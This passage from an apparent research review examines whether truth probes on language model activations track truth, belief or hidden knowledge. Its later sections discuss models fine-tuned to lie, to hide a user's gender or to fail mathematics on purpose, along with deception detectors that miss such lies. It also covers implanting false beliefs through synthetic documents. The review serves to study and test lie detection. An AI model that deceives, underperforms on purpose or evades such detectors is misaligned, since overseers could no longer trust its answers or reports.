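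Conformal prediction can let a probe abstain. It compares a new score with the scores of labeled examples and accepts each label for which the score is not unusual. If it accepts both labels or neither, the statement counts as neither true nor false. Even with this option, three probes trained only on true and false statements, including difference in means and the detector of Bürger and colleagues, often confidently labeled statements about invented things true or false. A high score along a truth direction therefore doesn't establish that the model knows anything about the subject.

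Probes trained on all three kinds of statement did much better, so the activations also contain information that distinguishes the invented statements. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also conclude that models do not represent truth and falsehood as opposites. They trained one probe to separate true statements from all others and another to separate false statements from all others, and the two probes' directions were not opposite.

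This could happen even if truth and falsehood were opposite ends of one line. Suppose an activation's first entry encodes truth and its second encodes whether the model recognizes the things mentioned. True statements are at (1, 1), false ones at (−1, 1) and statements about invented things at (0, −1). The direction that leaves the widest gap between true statements and the rest is (2, 1), and the one for false statements is (−2, 1). Their cosine similarity is −0.6 rather than −1 because each direction must also separate out the statements about invented things.

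In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025), Dies, Maynard and colleagues compared statements about invented things with statements about well-known fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." They relabeled one kind as true, retrained a probe on the same activations and counted the factually true statements that it no longer classified as true. In the first version of the study, *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), relabeling the invented statements shifted the probe's boundary more than relabeling the fictional ones, which clustered together more.

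The language model doesn't change in this test, so the shift reflects where the statements lie in activation space, not how firmly the model believes anything. Dies and colleagues therefore also tested the models' answers. They put 100 invented or fictional statements in the prompt and asked the model to judge a true statement. Invented statements had the larger effect, and models often stopped accepting more than half of the true statements they had accepted before. But the models could also answer "neither true nor false", which counted as no longer accepting a statement, so they may not have judged the statements false.

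### What the conversation treats as true

A direction might track what counts as true within a conversation instead of what is true in the world. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues tested this, mainly on the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They fitted a direction to basic yes/no questions, each answered once correctly and once incorrectly. Then they added a short exchange in which the user declares "opposite day" and the model gives two false answers. On new questions after this exchange, the direction scored wrong answers above right ones.

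The direction might have tracked which answer the model was supposed to give. Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted it with opposite-day examples included, still labeled according to the facts. They also gave the model two conversations that other people or models had written. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

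The separation is the right answer's score minus the wrong answer's, summed over all the questions. If the right answer scores 3 and the wrong one −1, the question contributes 4. If the scores change to −1 and 2, it contributes −3. The total stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic of the conversation. The model's own answers changed in a similar way.

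| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The direction did not simply track the claims in the text. A science fiction story about a civilization inside the sun hardly changed the scores, but in a scripted argument between two language models about whether they were conscious, the scores switched back and forth as Gemma changed sides. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the direction reflects the role the model is playing rather than a lasting change in its knowledge. This fits Ghosh's finding that giving a model a persona shifts truth-probe readings.

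The experiments cover only a few conversations, and people could dispute the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?", a question about subjective experience. The questions about chakras are a clearer test. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter model and small in the 4-billion-parameter one. Still, the results show that a lie detector could fail on the topic under discussion while still passing checks on general facts.

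### What training has made the model believe

If a direction tracks belief, teaching a model a falsehood should move that falsehood towards the "true" end. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried this with 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Their most successful method, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treated the claim as true, mixed with ordinary web text.

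They then applied a truth probe that they had fitted to general knowledge. For most kinds of claim, the probe usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the real fact as false. The exceptions were blatant falsehoods, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. This shows that the direction does not track truth itself, since the training changed only the model. A measure of the model's beliefs should change in this way.

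However, a persuasive system prompt had much the same effect on the probe as training on the documents. Models given only the prompt often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, or when instructed to rely on common sense. Models trained on the documents mostly kept to it. The probe therefore gave similar readings for claims that a model would defend and claims that it would soon abandon.

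Slocum and colleagues also tested whether any linear probe could detect the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and included 20 topics about which they had implanted nothing. For each of the 60 topics, they trained a probe on the other 59 and tested it on that one. Because some implanted claims were true, the probe could not succeed just by detecting which claims were implanted.

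These probes flagged most of the false claims. They missed all the claims about events after the model's training data ended, and three of the five about events shortly before then. But the model may still treat a flagged claim as true, because the probe seemed to respond partly to how normal a statement was, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does.

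Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, looked for signs of disbelief without a truth probe. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim in a special tag before its document. They wanted the model to accept any new claim in the tag. They used an averaged Jacobian to translate middle-layer activations into words, and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared.

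In the original model, these words became prominent when the tag contained a false claim. In the trained model, they were no more prominent for false claims than for true ones, even when the false claim was new. Yet this model gave up its claims under pressure more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim. The lack of a sign of disbelief is therefore not enough to show that a model firmly believes a claim.

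Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. They warn that training against a measure of belief makes the measure harder to trust. A truth direction would also become harder to trust if developers rewarded a model based on the direction's readings.

### Conditions for calling it a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein reject some researchers' argument that a system trained only to predict text can't have beliefs. They say it confuses the goal of training with the means of achieving it. Natural selection favours reproduction, yet humans track the truth in many areas as a by-product. Whether language models also do so is an open question. To answer it, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

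Accuracy requires the beliefs a probe reads to be mostly true on subjects the model should know. There is good evidence that probes meet this condition for simple statements in large models. The evidence is less informative on harder subjects, where a low score could come from the model's ignorance or from a poor probe.

Coherence requires a direction's readings to respect logic and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. The directions tested meet this condition only partly. Directions fitted to both affirmative and negated statements can handle "not" but do less well on "and" and "or", and directions fitted to simple statements failed on statements about counts over five cities.

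Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects, so Herrmann and Levinstein would not accept a direction whose sign had to be reversed for some of them. Transfer from number comparisons to Spanish words and transfer among definitions, logic and ethics both support uniformity. The poor results on lies and on answers to different kinds of questions count against it, so this condition is also only partly met.

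Use means that the model should rely on the representation as a person relies on a belief. Marks and Tegmark could change whether a model labeled a statement "TRUE" or "FALSE", but a belief should also affect other decisions. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. It would be evidence of use if moving the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" made the model recommend the newspaper.

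Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested whether truth directions affect recall. They changed the activation at the end of unfinished statements such as "The city of Riga is in", then compared the effect on the probability of the correct ending with the effect on a random ending of the same length. Their own probe's truth direction had a specific effect on the correct ending of 0.44, in units of the variation that their statistical model left unexplained, compared with 0.16 for difference in means. This is some evidence that the model uses the direction, but recalling a country differs from making a decision based on a belief. Ghosh also found that removing truth directions barely weakened a persona's effect on answers. For both reasons, use is the least well supported condition.

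Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether beliefs must also be stable over time. If they must, the results of Lampinen and colleagues are a further problem, because readings that change with each speaker in a scripted argument seem to reflect what each character would accept rather than a belief the model holds throughout.

### The argument from Tarski's theorem

In *Truth is not a direction*, Jansma (2026) argues that no probe can fully capture truth. The argument rests on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for all its own sentences. Jansma applies it to the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." The probe misclassifies this sentence whichever answer it gives. If the probe outputs TRUE, the sentence is wrong about the score and therefore false. If the probe outputs FALSE, the sentence is right about the score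 and therefore true.

Allowing degrees of truth solves only part of the problem. If truth ranges from 0 to 1, and the negation of a sentence with value x has the value 1 − x, then "This sentence is not true" can consistently have the value 0.5, since 0.5 = 1 − 0.5. But no value works for "This sentence has a truth value less than 0.5". Any value below 0.5 would make the sentence true, so its value should be 1, and any other value would make it false, so its value should be 0.

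Jansma also tested a small probe for the model Qwen3.5-4B on paradoxical self-referential sentences. The probe correctly classified 94% of 36 ordinary test sentences, but its scores for the paradoxical ones showed no clear pattern. Self-reference alone was not the cause, because the probe correctly scored "This sentence is written in English".

The argument rules out a probe that is right about every English sentence, but this is a weak restriction. It applies to any procedure that labels every sentence true or false, whether or not it uses a direction, and it guarantees mistakes only on sentences about the probe's own output. A probe could still be right about every statement on geography or medicine, and Jansma agrees that probes work surprisingly well in simple cases. A probe that can leave sentences unlabeled could avoid the mistake on the first sentence.

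The argument also does not rule out a perfect probe for belief. If a model believes the paradoxical sentence, a belief probe should output TRUE. The sentence is then false, but the probe has correctly reported what the model believes.

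## Do activations hold facts that the model does not state?

A model may answer a question wrongly even though a probe on its activations ranks the right answer first. This may mean that the model holds a fact it doesn't state, or that the researcher asked the question badly. A model has hidden knowledge only if a probe on its activations recovers more facts than the best method that uses only its outputs.

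Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, turn this into a measurement. For each question they collect right and wrong answers, give every answer a score, and compute

K = (right-wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right-wrong pairs).

An internal score may use the model's activations, while an external score may use only its token probabilities. By their definition, a model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin. Nobody can test every external score, so a gap shows only that the probe beat those the researchers tested.

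### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the greedy answer, the text a model writes when it always takes the most probable next token. A researcher can also sample many answers and keep the most common one, or compute the probability the model assigns to each candidate answer. These methods all measure what the model tends to write. A different method is to show the model an answer, ask whether it is correct, and record the probability of "True". This measures whether the model can recognize a correct answer, and models can often recognize answers that they can't produce.

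In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Probability as text | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
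| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. Text probability ranks three of them correctly, placing "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none. Asking the model about each answer ranks five pairs correctly, so comparing the probe with text probability alone would have exaggerated the probe's advantage. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it gives every answer, even "Volvo Buses", a probability below 0.5, so the usual threshold would reject all six.

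### Right answers that a model never writes

Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on roughly 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, used another language model to grade them, and added the right answer if it had not come up. They fitted the probe, a logistic regression, to answers from about 2,000 other questions.

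The probe had a higher K than all three external scores for every model and relation. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. The best external score was always the probability of "True". Without that score, Llama's gap would have been much larger.

On 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not written a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave it a probability below 1%. The probe can't have succeeded on these questions by detecting which answer was most probable as text. This result is the study's best evidence that activations contain facts the model fails to produce.

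The practical gain was small. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score gave 23.7% accuracy, compared with 21.2% for the greedy answer and 22.3% for the most probable sampled answer. Accuracy would have been 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates. This comparison does not include choosing answers by the probability of "True", the probe's strongest competitor.

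The probe also had an advantage in the main test because it was trained on labeled answers about the same four relations, while the external scores used no labels. Some of the gap may therefore come from the probe having learned to correct for the model's biases. A fairer comparison would use a classifier fitted to the external scores with the same labels.

### Errors that a probe can detect

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had four models answer questions in free-form text and trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. They found that probes worked best on activations at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models. The output scores come from logits, which the model converts into token probabilities. Each output column shows the better of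 two results, one using only the exact answer and one without that restriction.

| Model and questions | Best logit score | Asking "True" | Probe, last token | Probe, exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, Winobias | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
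| Llama 3 8B, Winobias | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.95 |

Whether a probe outperforms the model's logits can depend on which token is used. On TriviaQA, the Mistral probe did worse than the logits at the last token but clearly better at the tokens of the exact answer.

Detecting an error also doesn't require knowing the right answer. Winobias tests whether a model relies on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to, so a probe could do well on it by recognizing sentences that go against a stereotype. This explanation is less plausible for the TriviaQA results, but the gap there is only 0.04 for Llama.

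Orgad and colleagues then tested each probe on the other datasets. Most probes had an AUROC above 0.5, but they rarely outperformed the logits unless the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. This held even though the scoring counted reversed probes as successes, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. The earlier evidence that truth directions transfer may therefore partly reflect confidence that can also be measured from the output.

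They also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers to the same question. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions, including the group where the model usually repeated one wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. Some of this gain comes from how they formed the groups, because choosing the most common answer always fails in that group. But the probe still had to pick the right answer from among the wrong ones.

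Armstrong and colleagues found that similar directions greatly improved accuracy on TruthfulQA but did not improve it on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, a direction fitted to 50 questions raised accuracy from 29–40% to 72–81% across five models. The baseline used each answer's probability as text, adjusted for length, and Zou and colleagues had already shown that asking for a rating can do much better than text probability on these questions. On TriviaQA, a model wrote its own answers, and a direction fitted to science questions was used to choose among five of them. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the greedy answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the TriviaQA result to the difference in format between the short answers used to fit the direction and the longer ones the model wrote.

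### What activations add to the output

A model's uncertainty may show in both its activations and its token probabilities. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the probes' signal across 14 models. Methods that used only the output could not recover the rest, so the activations held some information that the output did not show. The amount depended on the model's architecture and training.

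*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measures how much activations add to a baseline that combines several kinds of information from the output. On multiple-choice questions, adding activations raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a task about whether identifiers exist in a knowledge base, the gains were only 0.002 and 0.004, even though a probe on activations alone did better on this task than on the multiple-choice questions. The gains were smaller because the output baseline was already close to perfect, so a probe's own accuracy is a poor measure of how much information it reads that is missing from the output.

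Features of the prompt can predict whether a model will answer correctly about as well as probes on its activations. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the two, using prompt features such as the question's category. Probes improved predictions by at most about 3 percentage points over prompt features, which was within the variation between test runs, and did worse on obscure questions. The paper argues that a model must encode whether it will refuse, because that is its own decision, but need not encode whether its answer matches the world.

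*Revealing economic facts* (2025) suggests that activations can hold information that the model does not state. Linear models fitted to activations with a few dozen labeled examples often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's written answers did, especially for less common statistics. This was also true for a reasoning model that could work at length before answering. The labels don't fully explain the advantage, because linear models fitted to other statistics could also beat the written answers. However, other ways of using the language model's output might give better estimates than its written answers.

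These findings are compatible with those of Gekhman and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues. The earlier studies tested whether a probe beats each output score separately, while the later ones mostly tested how much activations add to a predictor that already has the other information. A probe can beat every output score and still add little to such a predictor. Results also depend on whether the test ranks answers to the same question or classifies answers to many questions, because detecting difficult questions helps only with classification. A stricter test of hidden knowledge would have the probe rank many answers to each question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and compare it with a combination of output scores fitted with the same labels.

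### Models trained to answer falsely

A model may also have learned to give a wrong answer. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models separately on each of 12 sets of yes/no questions, producing 96 models. Each learned to answer correctly if the prompt mentioned Alice and to make a systematic mistake if it mentioned Bob. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false.

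Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. The right answer and the model's answer are the same for Alice, so a probe could learn to read either one. Only Bob's prompts reveal which it has learned. They measured this as

(A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor),

where A is the probe's AUROC. The ceiling comes from a probe trained with correct labels on Alice's prompts, and the floor from a probe trained with Bob's labels on his own prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, its AUROC was 0.79, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and it recovered 75%.

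Probes in later layers sometimes followed Bob's answers instead, so Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where a probe reached at least 95% of its best improvement over guessing on Alice's prompts. On the easy-to-hard test, contrast-consistent search and the top-component method each recovered 54%. Fitting them without labels on all the prompts, including Bob's, reduced this to 15% and 36% respectively, which removed their main advantage.

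This is stronger evidence than Burns and colleagues got from misleading prefixes, which had little effect on most models' answers. But anyone can still get the model to state the right answer by replacing "Bob" with "Alice" in the prompt. Training the model to answer correctly for Alice may also have made the right answer more likely to remain in the activations for Bob.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in models rewarded for answering truthfully in one role and deceptively in another. A probe fitted only to truthful cases scored close to zero on deceptive ones, as expected if it had learned to detect the model's answer rather than the truth. A probe fitted to both kinds of cases recovered the truth perfectly. But steering a Gemma model along that probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the model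 used the information the probe recovered.

### Detecting lies

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes*, tried to detect deception rather than recover the right answer. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, describe and repeat the method. The method is to put an instruction to be honest or deceptive before factual statements, cut off the last five words of each statement, and fit a linear probe to the last five remaining tokens. A reply's score is the probe's average output over the reply's tokens.

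Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported detecting at least 96% of deceptive replies in a role-playing test, with a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies. Cooney and colleagues found that the released code had set this threshold using scores for individual tokens instead of averages for whole replies. Correcting the error reduced the detection rate to 73.2%.

Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They asked the models trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty, and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

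They also fine-tuned two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters to hide various behaviors, producing 13 trained models. One kind answers as if the user were a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately gets mathematics questions wrong when they are in English. The table compares three detectors on prompted lies and on the trained models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies accepted, so guessing gives 0.5.

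| Detector | Prompted lies: balanced accuracy / AUROC | Trained models: balanced accuracy / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.52 / 0.75 |
| Probe on the answer to "Did you lie?" | 0.81 / 0.87 | 0.65 / 0.75 |
| Probabilities of answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 / 0.93 | 0.50 / 0.62 |

The first probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to chance, but its AUROC was 0.75, so it still usually gave lies higher scores than honest replies. Much of its failure therefore came from the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues had set using ordinary chat replies.

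Fine-tuning does not explain all the drops either. When Cooney and colleagues prompted a model to hide the user's gender, rather than fine-tuning it to, the first and third detectors were close to chance in balanced accuracy, so they generalized poorly to that kind of lie with or without training. The "Did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the prompted version, so fine-tuning probably caused its drop.

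The fourth detector was another language model that read the reasoning the model wrote before its reply. It scored 0.82 on the trained models, but Cooney and colleagues had discarded replies whose written reasoning showed no clear sign of the hidden belief, which gave this detector an advantage.

Probes may also learn to detect something other than lying. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight earlier probes on 8,916 answers from three models. The models wrote half of these answers while playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many probes failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same character instruction.

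Von Klinski and colleagues tested whether probes still recognize true answers when the false ones follow an instruction, are more probable as text, or match a character's private belief, all of which often go with truth. In the instruction test, for example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score "(13)" above "[11]", even though "(13)" has the wrong brackets. Every earlier probe failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained partly on facts whose correct answers broke an instruction, passed all three and separated true from false answers best overall. This suggests that poorly chosen training data caused at least some of the earlier failures.

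### Proving what a model believes

These results are hard to interpret without knowing what the model believes. If researchers fine-tune a model to say that the sky is green, it may be lying, it may have come to believe the claim, or it may have learned to produce the words automatically. A lie detector that doesn't flag the statement is wrong only if the model is lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes the same point about prompts, which sometimes seem to change a model's beliefs instead of making it lie.

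Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that researchers had previously trained to deceive and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Asking the models isn't a reliable check, because even the original Llama 3.3 70B, the basis for many such models, falsely admitted to four hidden behaviors when answering 17.5–20% of the relevant questions.

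For their own models, Cooney and colleagues required the hidden belief to appear in the written reasoning, then tested whether it affected answers to new kinds of questions. In one test, the models translated text into French, where the verb ending depended on the speaker's gender. Models built from one base model used the gender they had learned in 60% of cases, and models built from the other did so in 78%. The models trained to fail at mathematics reasoned about failing on purpose in 94% of new problems. These results are good evidence that the beliefs extended beyond the training examples, but they can't prove that a model held the belief when it gave a particular false answer.

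Von Klinski and colleagues avoid some of this difficulty by defining a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant. They checked for consistency by sampling five answers to each question. Their labels are easier to verify, but a false statement counts as a lie even if playing a character has temporarily changed what the model believes.

Requiring proof that a model believes the opposite of what it says is also circular, because that proof is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build tests only from lies they already have some way to expose, and these may be easier to detect than the lies a capable model would tell to hide its goals.
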